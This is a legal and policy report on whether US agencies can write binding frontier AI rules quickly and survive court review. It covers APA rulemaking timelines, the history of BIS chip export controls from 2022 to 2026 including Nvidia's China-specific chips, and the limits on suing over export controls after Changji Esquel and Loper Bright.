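# Can US agencies write frontier AI rules fast enough and still survive court review?

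## How federal agencies make rules and how courts review them

Congress tends to write statutes in broad terms and leave the detail to federal agencies. The agencies fill it in mainly by issuing rules, also called regulations, which have the force of law. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni et al., 2026) counted 2,441 rules in 2025, when Congress passed 68 laws. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules and how courts review them. An agency that wants to bind the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time, must follow the APA unless Congress has exempted it.

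A major federal rule commonly takes more than a year to complete, and some take a decade, while leading developers release new frontier models every few months. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government might license AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) concluded that a licensing scheme could survive in court, and that its largest obstacle would be the constraints on agency rulemaking.

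### How long a rule takes

Estimates of how long a rule takes depend on the starting point. The time from proposal to final rule is the easiest to measure, because agencies publish both in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) measured it for four decades of Interior Department rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* started earlier, from a rule's first listing in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules that agencies are working on. So did *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, whose results the law blog Legal Planet reported in *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, went back further by asking four agencies when they had begun work on 16 rules. Medical Xpress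 (2014) described a study of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that also counted the phase before the proposal.

| Measured by | Rules | Clock starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposals of 1976–1990 | Published proposal | About 65% within one year, 90% within two |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Median 401 days |
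| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First agenda listing | About 2.5 years |
| GAO | 16 case studies | Agency's estimate of when work began | Average just over 4 years |
| Medical Xpress | The FDA's most important rules, 2000–2012 | Phase before the proposal | Median 7.3 years |

"Major" and "economically significant" rules are nearly the same category, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The Cato and Public Citizen figures therefore cover similar rules, measured from the same starting point, but differ by a factor of two. Part of the gap may come from a small number of very slow rules, which raise an average much more than a median. In the Cato sample, 46% of rules took less than a year, while 40 of the 361 took more than five years.

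Rulemaking time also varies widely by agency. The median rule took just over a year at the office that runs Medicare and about two and a half years at the Environmental Protection Agency's air office. The four rules from the workplace safety agency took a decade on average. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or new subjects usually take longer and that a deadline from Congress or a court speeds them up. A first binding rule on frontier models would be both new and complex, so without a deadline the slower figures are probably the better guide.

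### The ordinary route

Most rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so the process begins with a statute. Mark and Scher think licensing frontier models would require a new statute.

Staff then define the problem, gather data, compare options and draft the rule and a preamble that explains it. For most of the 16 rules GAO studied, this stage took at least as long as everything after the proposal.

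If the draft rule is significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. A rule can count as significant because of its cost or because it raises novel legal or policy issues, and a frontier AI rule would very likely qualify on the second ground. OIRA generally has 90 days for its review, which typically takes about two and a half months according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026). The review often changes the text. GAO found changes to 10 of the 12 case-study rules that OIRA reviewed. In February 2025 President Trump extended the review to agencies that had been independent of it, as Dobkin and colleagues report. In October 2025 OIRA promised faster reviews for agencies removing a regulation, but not for those adding a requirement. It said it would finish within 28 days, or within 14 when the agency considers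 the old rule plainly unlawful.

The agency next publishes its proposal, which must cite the agency's legal authority and set out the terms of the rule or the issues involved. The comment period commonly runs 30 to 60 days. Anyone may comment, and most agencies post the comments on a public website, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes. Staff read the comments, change the rule or explain why they have not, and send a significant rule back to OIRA. The APA generally requires agencies to wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days for major rules and gives Congress a chance to reject them, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

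Two White House reviews of typical length, a comment period and the 60-day delay add up to eight or nine months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. A president can shorten the reviews because they are required by executive order, but agencies can shorten or skip the delays in the two statutes only under exceptions that Congress wrote.

### What comments are for

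Public comments give officials information they lack. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed rules, lists cases in which a final rule adopted a specific term or figure that was in a comment but not in the proposal. In one, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a safety order on Boeing aircraft, and a commenter pointed out that operators would need a fixed date by which Boeing had to release its service data. The information gap is wider for frontier models because developers hold most of the knowledge about what their systems can do and what a given test would cost.

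They also catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Leahey found in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* that most of the individual commands in a proposed rule do not reach the final rule unchanged. GAO lists two more benefits, fair treatment of the people affected and political accountability, which matter because nobody elects the officials who write rules. People may accept a rule more readily if someone has heard their objection to it.

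The last use of comments is legal, because the comments and the agency's answers form a record that a judge can read later. An agency does not have to answer every comment, but it must address the material points. A serious objection that it ignored is among the first things a challenger will raise.

### What a court asks

A company that a final rule harms can usually sue to have it set aside. The judge may have to consider four things.

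One question for a court reviewing a rule is whether the statute allowed it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court also requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

Courts also check whether the agency followed the required procedure. Judges have struck down rules because the proposal did not foreshadow the final version, or because the agency withheld studies that it relied on. But the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges may not impose procedures, such as oral hearings with witnesses, that the statutes do not require.

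Courts also review the agency's reasoning. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice on the record it had at the time. The leading case is *State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts because it said the belts would do little good. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, since officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. Lower courts took the case as approval of what lawyers call hard look review, a close examination of the agency's evidence and logic. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) complains that judges have turned the "concise general" statement of a rule's basis and purpose required by the APA into a document of hundreds of pages.

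Finally, the rule must be constitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing civil fines from the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury, so the commission could no longer impose those fines through its own judges. AI rules are more likely to raise free speech disputes. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They think a requirement to get a license before releasing a model could survive in court, but an order to keep AI research secret would face much stricter review.

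### Vacatur, stay and injunction

When a challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, a court order that cancels the rule. The agency then has to start again or give up. Sometimes a judge sends a flawed rule back and leaves it in force while the agency repairs it.

A stay suspends a rule while the case goes on, and it can effectively end the rule. The Supreme Court stayed the Clean Power Plan, a rule on power-plant emissions, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The next administration repealed the plan, and it never took effect, as Brookings recounts in *As technology races forward* (2024). If a court stayed a frontier AI rule for a year, developers could release several new generations of models in that time.

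An injunction orders officials to do something or to stop, on pain of contempt of court, but it does not cancel the rule itself. To get one early in a case, a challenger must show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to the other side and the public interest. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people outside the lawsuit. It left open whether the same limit applies when a court vacates a rule under the APA, so vacatur became more useful to industry groups that want a rule canceled for everyone.

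### Does procedure slow agencies down?

Administrative lawyers have argued for more than thirty years over whether these requirements keep agencies from acting. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity 1992) is the classic statement that they do. McGarity later wrote in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* that presidents, courts and Congress had added more analysis to a simple process, and that judges had begun to probe the technical basis of each rule. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore prepares its defense in advance with more studies and longer explanations. Rules take years longer, agencies drop some of them, and officials look for instruments that need no public comment. McGarity does not want to abolish this model of rulemaking, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee that public comment and the right to sue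 are among its great virtues.

Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Interior Department. If rulemaking had seized up in the mid-1970s, they reasoned, the department should afterward have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals and taken longer over the rest. Its yearly output instead rose by more than half, and the share of proposals that became final rules barely changed, from 89% to 88%. Delay did increase, with the share of proposals that became final within 200 days falling from about 80% before 1976 to about 40% afterward. The Yackees thought this tolerable because fewer than 1% of rules took five years and some of the extra time went into better explanations. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014.

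Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), a study of agencies across the government, found that procedural constraints might speed rules up. Cary Coglianese's article about the study, *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), noted that White House review was associated with faster completion for most rules and added delay only for the minority that had already stalled. The Yackees guess that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will read.

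Pierce replied that measuring from the proposal leaves out the years of preparation before it. A study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules had found that they took about four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. He also objected to the sample, writing that the problem is the hundred or so high-stakes, contentious rules each year, and that nobody claims routine rules are slow.

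Pierce seems clearly right on the first point. The second is harder to judge, and he concedes that studies of high-stakes rules mostly cover one rule or a few. The Cato sample is larger and consists entirely of economically significant rules. Its median of 13 months does not suggest paralysis, though that figure also leaves out work done before the first listing. The sample includes 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under two 2010 statutes, on banking and health insurance. Agencies can evidently move quickly when Congress has just given them a mandate and the White House wants results. None of these datasets can show the rules that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. Jordan thinks critics overstate the harm from court review, but concedes in *Ossification Revisited* that it may deter agencies from writing complex rules, and a frontier AI rule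 would be complex.

### Other instruments, and the exceptions to prior comment

McGarity's point about substitutes matters because an agency in a hurry has several alternatives to writing a rule. A rule governs the future conduct of everyone in a category. One alternative is an order, which decides a named party's case, for example by granting or refusing a license. An order needs no public comment and can be quick, but it binds only that party, who can usually challenge it in court.

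An agency uses guidance to tell the public how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance can be a manual, a letter or a speech, and an agency can issue it overnight. The agency cannot punish anyone just for departing from it, and a judge who finds that it binds people in practice may treat it as a rule issued without the required steps. Under a voluntary agreement, a company may agree to let the government test a model before release, but it can withdraw unless the terms amount to a contract. Outsiders will rarely find anything in such an agreement to challenge in court.

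An agency need not ask for comments first if one of these exceptions applies. Most of them allow a binding rule, but the ones for interpretive rules and general statements of policy cover only guidance:

- Good cause covers cases where prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and agencies often use it for an interim final rule, which binds first and takes comments afterward.
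- Rules on military or foreign affairs functions are exempt.
- So are rules on an agency's own management and personnel.
- The exception for public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts covered the Treasury's 2021 rule on pandemic aid to state and local governments.
- Interpretive rules explain what existing law already requires and create no new duties.
- General statements of policy announce how an agency intends to act, without binding the public.
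- Rules of agency organization, procedure or practice govern how the agency conducts its business.
- Congress can also write an exemption into another statute, as it did in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which takes export controls out of the APA's comment requirements and most of its court review.

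## The chip export controls of 2022 to 2026

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exemption benefits the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also spares BIS the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Since October 2022 BIS has used this freedom to limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how much computing power they can rent abroad. Five of its rules show how the process has worked:

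| Subject of the rule | Released | Took effect | Comments due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and chipmaking equipment | October 7, 2022 | October 7, 12 and 21, 2022 | December 12, 2022 |
| New test for AI chips | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | December 18, 2023 |
| Memory chips and chipmaking equipment | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024 | January 31, 2025 |
| Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | January 13, 2026 | January 15, 2026 | No comment period |
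| Remote access through foreign data centers | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | January 19, 2027 |

The table gives BIS's original comment deadlines. BIS later extended the deadline for the 2022 rule. That rule took effect in stages, which the law firm Hogan Lovells described in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022).

### How Nvidia designed around the 2022 limits

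The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the bureau would deny license applications by default. The stated aim was to keep China from using the chips for advanced weapons, surveillance and military AI.

A chip needed a license only if it reached both of two limits. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The exchange speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly share results, and fast processors sit idle if the data arrives slowly.

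Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 on performance and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either number, and it lowered the link speed. The A800, its version for China, was an A100 with the link slowed to 400. Nvidia adapted the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 while keeping an AI processing speed more than three times the limit.

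Nvidia confirmed the A800 on November 7, 2022, 31 days after BIS released the rule and 17 days after the chip limits took effect on October 21 (Gibson Dunn, *US New Export Controls on China for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology*, 2022). Nvidia had extra time to prepare because the government had told it of similar limits by letter in August. It announced the H800 on March 21, 2023. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the H800's slower link did not prevent serious work.

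### The 2023 test

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. It now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count each one as two operations when they advertise a chip's speed, so the formula includes a factor of 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the formula uses the one that gives the highest result.

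Nvidia advertises the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The fastest version of the H100 runs at about 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same results, because both chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long.

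| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | License needed for China under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,830 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,830 | No | Yes |

Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license, as did any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimeter was high enough. This density limit keeps a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fall under 4,800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported that BIS also required exporters to notify it before selling some chips just below the main limits.

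Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density below the limits, but very fast memory. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for it, this time by writing to Nvidia.

### Nearly a year to close the gap

BIS released the new test 344 days after Nvidia confirmed the A800 and 210 days after Nvidia announced the H800. The rule generally took effect on November 17, 2023, which was 375 days after the A800 confirmation and 241 days after the H800 announcement. But Nvidia told investors that the government made the requirement effective immediately for its data-center chips on October 23, so those sales had to stop earlier, 350 days after the A800 confirmation and 216 days after the H800 announcement.

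That is a long time for an agency that does not have to ask for comments first, and only a little shorter than the Cato Institute's median for ordinary major rules. BIS spent part of the year on work that any careful agency would have to do. It received 43 comments on 78 topics and consulted extensively about the chip limits with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The exemption removed the legally required waiting periods, but BIS still had to devise a test that Nvidia could not easily design around.

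### Tighter in 2024, looser in January 2026

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and to more chipmaking equipment produced outside the United States. US export controls can apply to a product made abroad if its maker used American technology, which is how they cover Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan. The December rule took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

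In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same exemption to relax a control. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a license to send certain chips from the United States to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, although its TPP is the same as the H100's and more than three times the level at which a chip needs a license.

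The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of the product as it ships to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

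BIS issued the January rule as a final rule, effective on publication. People who thought the sales were dangerous had no formal chance to object, even afterward, whereas chipmakers had been able to comment on the 2022 rule within two months. The exemption lets BIS weaken a control as quickly and easily as it can impose one, and a later administration could reverse the January rule just as fast.

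### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could often rent one in another country. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a data-center operator in Singapore, is suspected of such rentals, McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

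The November 2026 rule restricts remote access to advanced chips through an end-use control, which means that the need for a license depends on what someone will do with an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company is covered if either it or its parent company has its headquarters in one of these places.

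At 15,830 TPP per H100, the 12,000,000 TPP threshold equals about 758 chips, or 95 servers with the usual eight chips each. An earlier BIS figure implies nearly the same TPP per chip. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated a quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run models and train modest ones, but a single data center would need a license to host a training run like V3's.

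The limit applies to all such customers of a data center together, and operators must add up the computing power of linked data centers that work as one. An operator might still keep several unconnected sites just under the limit, much as Nvidia did with link speed. Morrison Foerster already advises companies to consider which of their sites count as linked and whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting up the chips would make it harder to train one large model on them, so this workaround looks less useful than the A800 was.

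The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the main exemptions. Companies headquartered in the US can receive chips in the five countries without a license if their suppliers file monthly reports. The data-center control does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.

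BIS filed the 132-page text on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The government again relied on ECRA to skip prior comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public has until January 19, 2027 to comment. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license.

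### Did BIS already have this power?

ECRA authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, but it does not explicitly mention remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would add it. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations. The *Remote Access Security Act* page on PolicySoup, a bill tracker, lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee.

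Opponents of the November rule can cite the House debate, in which the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items," according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A company fighting the rule could argue that the House would not have voted to grant a power BIS already had, and that BIS itself had long taken a narrower view of its power. BIS qualified that view in 2025, when it warned that renting out chips to train AI models could require a license if the training might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes.

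The 2026 vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes spell out a power just to end a dispute about it. The November rule also does not regulate every rental. Its main requirement applies to shipping chips, which ECRA plainly covers, and BIS has long made licenses depend on how a buyer will use an item.

BIS's authority is less certain over chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips do not move when the company renews the contract, so BIS has to treat their continued or changed use as something it can license. The rule requires such operators to get a license or "face future export restrictions," which means BIS could withhold chips they have not yet bought. BIS has firmer authority to do that than to penalize the rental. Morrison Foerster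 calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable."

The bill would go further than the rule in at least one respect, because it would cover chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia. Those chips were never exported, so an end-use control on exports appears not to cover them. Most likely, BIS can already block chip exports for this use but needs Congress to let it regulate remote access itself. Because ECRA limits court review, a judge may never settle the question.

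### What late comments cost

BIS has defended taking comments after it issues rules by arguing that advance notice gives buyers time to stock up. It wrote in 2023 that if the 2022 rule had taken effect six months later, Chinese companies could have acquired important chipmaking tools and stockpiled parts for supercomputers. The rollout of the 2023 rule supports this argument. BIS gave exporters a month before most of the rule took effect, but six days after its release the government canceled that delay for Nvidia's data-center chips.

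Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex for all but a few specialists to follow. Some feared that smaller businesses would give up lawful sales to be safe. One commenter, who had spoken to BIS soon after publication, thought its staff were not ready to explain the rule. BIS disagreed that only a handful of people could understand it, but agreed that consulting industry first can prevent unintended effects. It also simplified the calculation for chips.

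The original rule applied the chip limits to "any other item" on the BIS control list that met or exceeded them, so exporters of quite different products had to work out whether something inside those products met the limits. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and would shut out basic American products. BIS replaced the phrase with specific entries in nine product categories in the 2023 rule, about 13 months after the original took effect. A draft for comment might well have exposed the problem, since the companies that sell the products know what is in them.

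The 2023 rule then needed corrections too. It had created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for some of the chips just below the main limits. In April 2024, after the exception had been in force for 139 days, BIS split it into two, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises export controls on semiconductor manufacturing and advanced computing items* (2024) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said the rule that made this change "corrects inadvertent errors" in the 2023 controls, but some of the changes were substantive, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024). The correction took effect on April 4, before the public could comment on it, with comments due on April 29.

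Chip designers have had to follow a third set of changes. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued procedures, which it said the public had requested, for checking whether a chip falls under the controls. Designers that wanted approved status under those procedures faced a deadline in spring 2026. That April the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. Before that date, the November rule narrowed the options for manufacturers that make chips for designers without approved status.

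The exemption also covers corrections, so BIS can fix a mistake as soon as it decides how, without the separate proposal and comment period that a correction may need under ordinary rulemaking. But the 2022 and 2023 mistakes took about 13 months and five months to fix, and companies had to comply with the flawed rules in the meantime.

Imposing a new limit on chip sales before taking comments seems justified, because buyers would use a comment period to stockpile chips. This is harder to justify for the November 2026 rule. The government took 311 days after the House vote to impose it, which left room for a 60-day comment period, and anyone following the debate in Congress already knew that restrictions on remote access were likely. A published draft might still have set off a rush to ship chips to the five added countries, but BIS could have imposed those license requirements at once and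 taken comments first on the data-center threshold. Under the rule as issued, operators with existing Chinese customers must have a license 29 days after comments close, which leaves BIS very little time to correct the threshold before then.

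## Changji Esquel v. Raimondo and the limits on suing over export controls

The exemption that lets BIS act so quickly is a single sentence in ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4821(a). As printed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), it provides that "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" three groups of APA sections:

- Section 551 defines terms such as "rule" and "order."
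- Sections 553 through 559 govern how agencies make rules, hold formal hearings and issue licenses. The comment requirement and the 30-day wait are both in section 553.
- Sections 701 through 706 are the judicial-review chapter. They give people harmed by an agency a right to sue and list the grounds on which a judge can set its action aside.

Congress left section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, in force. BIS must still offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and the president must notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations.

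Exporters can still sue without sections 701 through 706 of the APA. Long before the APA, judges could stop officials who had exceeded their legal powers, and they still can, through what is called ultra vires review. This review offers exporters little, as two decisions from July 2022 show. Both came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the cases against agencies.

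### A spinning mill in Xinjiang

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, a Chinese region where the US government has found that the authorities imprison Uyghurs and other minorities and force them to work. In July 2020 the Commerce Department said the mill used forced labor and added it, along with ten other Chinese companies, to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. The mill denied the allegation and petitioned for relief, but stayed on the list. The mill and its parent company sued and sought a preliminary injunction, which led to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022).

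The mill's best argument came from the text of ECRA. Section 4813(a)(2) requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of dangerous foreign persons and ties that list to the policy in section 4811(2)(A), which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a separate provision, section 4811(2)(D). The mill concluded that Congress had chosen the grounds for a listing and left out human-rights abuses.

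The court relied instead on section 4813(a)(16), which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA, unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, so the court thought the listing fell well within this power. The mill's lawyers had also conceded that the Secretary could probably create a separate list of human-rights abusers.

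### What a challenger has to show

An ultra vires claim succeeds only if the challenger can establish three things:

1. Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
2. The challenger has no other way to get a court to review the legal question.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory."

Companies challenging BIS can usually meet the first two conditions, because ECRA removes APA review but does not bar every lawsuit or provide another way to get review. The third is much harder to meet, as the D.C. Circuit had explained eleven days earlier in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022).

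BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to two recipients on the Entity List, a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued over BIS's position that a carrier can be liable for helping an illegal export without knowing it was illegal. FedEx argued that Congress had withdrawn only APA review, so a judge should ask whether BIS had exceeded its authority. The court answered that this would allow the same lawsuit Congress had prohibited, and that a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand."

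FedEx could not show that. ECRA requires willful conduct for criminal penalties but contains no state-of-mind requirement for civil ones, and the court had accepted a similar reading of the export rules in 1993. The court added that judges owe the executive further deference when a statute concerns foreign policy or national security.

### Why the mill's other arguments failed

The mill also invoked several canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to interpret unclear statutes. One is that when a law lists some things, it implicitly excludes others. The D.C. Circuit called this canon weak in cases about agencies, and weaker still in ultra vires review, because an implied exclusion is rarely a clear prohibition. Another is that a specific provision prevails over a general one, but this applies only when the two conflict, and the provision on the list did not mention human rights.

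The mill argued that if the catch-all power covered listings, the specific provision would have no purpose. The court replied that the specific provision requires some listings, while the catch-all permits others. More fundamentally, canons of interpretation help a judge choose between two plausible readings, and a statute with two plausible readings has not clearly forbidden anything. The canons therefore could not help the mill meet the third condition.

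In its last statutory argument, the mill pointed to a pending bill that would have added human-rights abuses to the grounds for mandatory listing, and argued that Congress would not grant a power the department already had. The court thought the bill might simply settle the dispute, and said that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command. The same reasoning would apply to opponents of the November 2026 remote-access rule if they relied on the House vote to extend ECRA to remote access.

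The courts decided the injunction request without reviewing the evidence of forced labor. BIS's regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, and the mill said the department had given none. The judges doubted that a breach of a regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. They also refused to examine the department's findings or explanation, because that would recreate the arbitrary-and-capricious review that Congress had barred. Eight months after the decision, BIS strengthened its authority by amending its regulations to confirm human-rights abuses as a basis for listing.

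### A reading can be wrong and still survive

Suppose a judge agreed with Changji Esquel that Congress tied the Entity List to certain threats in ECRA and that a catch-all provision should not override that limit. In an ordinary APA case, the judge would set the listing aside. But to do so in an ultra vires case, the judge would have to find a provision that clearly forbids listing human-rights abusers. ECRA has no such provision, so the listing would stand even though the judge thought Congress had not authorized it.

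The remote-access rule could survive in the same way. A data-center operator in Malaysia might persuade a judge that renting out chips it already owns is not a "transfer" that ECRA lets BIS control. It would probably still lose, because nothing in ECRA clearly prohibits BIS from regulating the rental.

| What a challenger disputes | Ordinary APA review | Ultra vires review of an export control |
|---|---|---|
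| The agency's reading of the statute | The judge decides which reading is best | The agency loses only if it violated a clear prohibition |
| The lack of public comment | The agency needs a valid exception | ECRA does not require comment |
| The facts and the explanation | The judge checks both | The judge checks neither |

### Does Loper Bright help challengers?

Two years after Changji Esquel lost, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." Section 4821(a) exempts export controls from section 706.

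Scholars and judges disagree about how far *Loper Bright* applies outside the APA. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act?*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Bulletin, argues that the decision should not govern most air-pollution rules, because Congress replaced section 706 for those rules with a provision that lacks the words *Loper Bright* relied on. The D.C. Circuit had already applied *Loper Bright* to such a rule in 2024 because it considered review under the two statutes essentially the same. That reasoning cannot apply to ECRA, which has no general review provision to compare with the APA's.

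In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) struck down a labor-board rule that it had once upheld by deferring to the board. The rule made the new owner of a business bargain with the existing union for up to a year, whether or not most employees supported the union. The court declined to defer this time, even though the labor statute has its own review provision. *Hospital Menonita and the Future of NLRB Deference* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, notes that the majority relied on the traditional role of judges as well as section 706. It counts four other appeals courts that have rejected deference to the labor board and one that still defers.

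An exporter could build on that decision by arguing that judges must always interpret statutes for themselves, whatever Congress does to section 706. But the labor statute gives employers a right to court review of the board's decisions, while ECRA takes that right away from exporters. Even if a judge in an ultra vires case interpreted ECRA independently and concluded that BIS was wrong, the judge would still have to ask whether the error was extreme enough to justify intervening.

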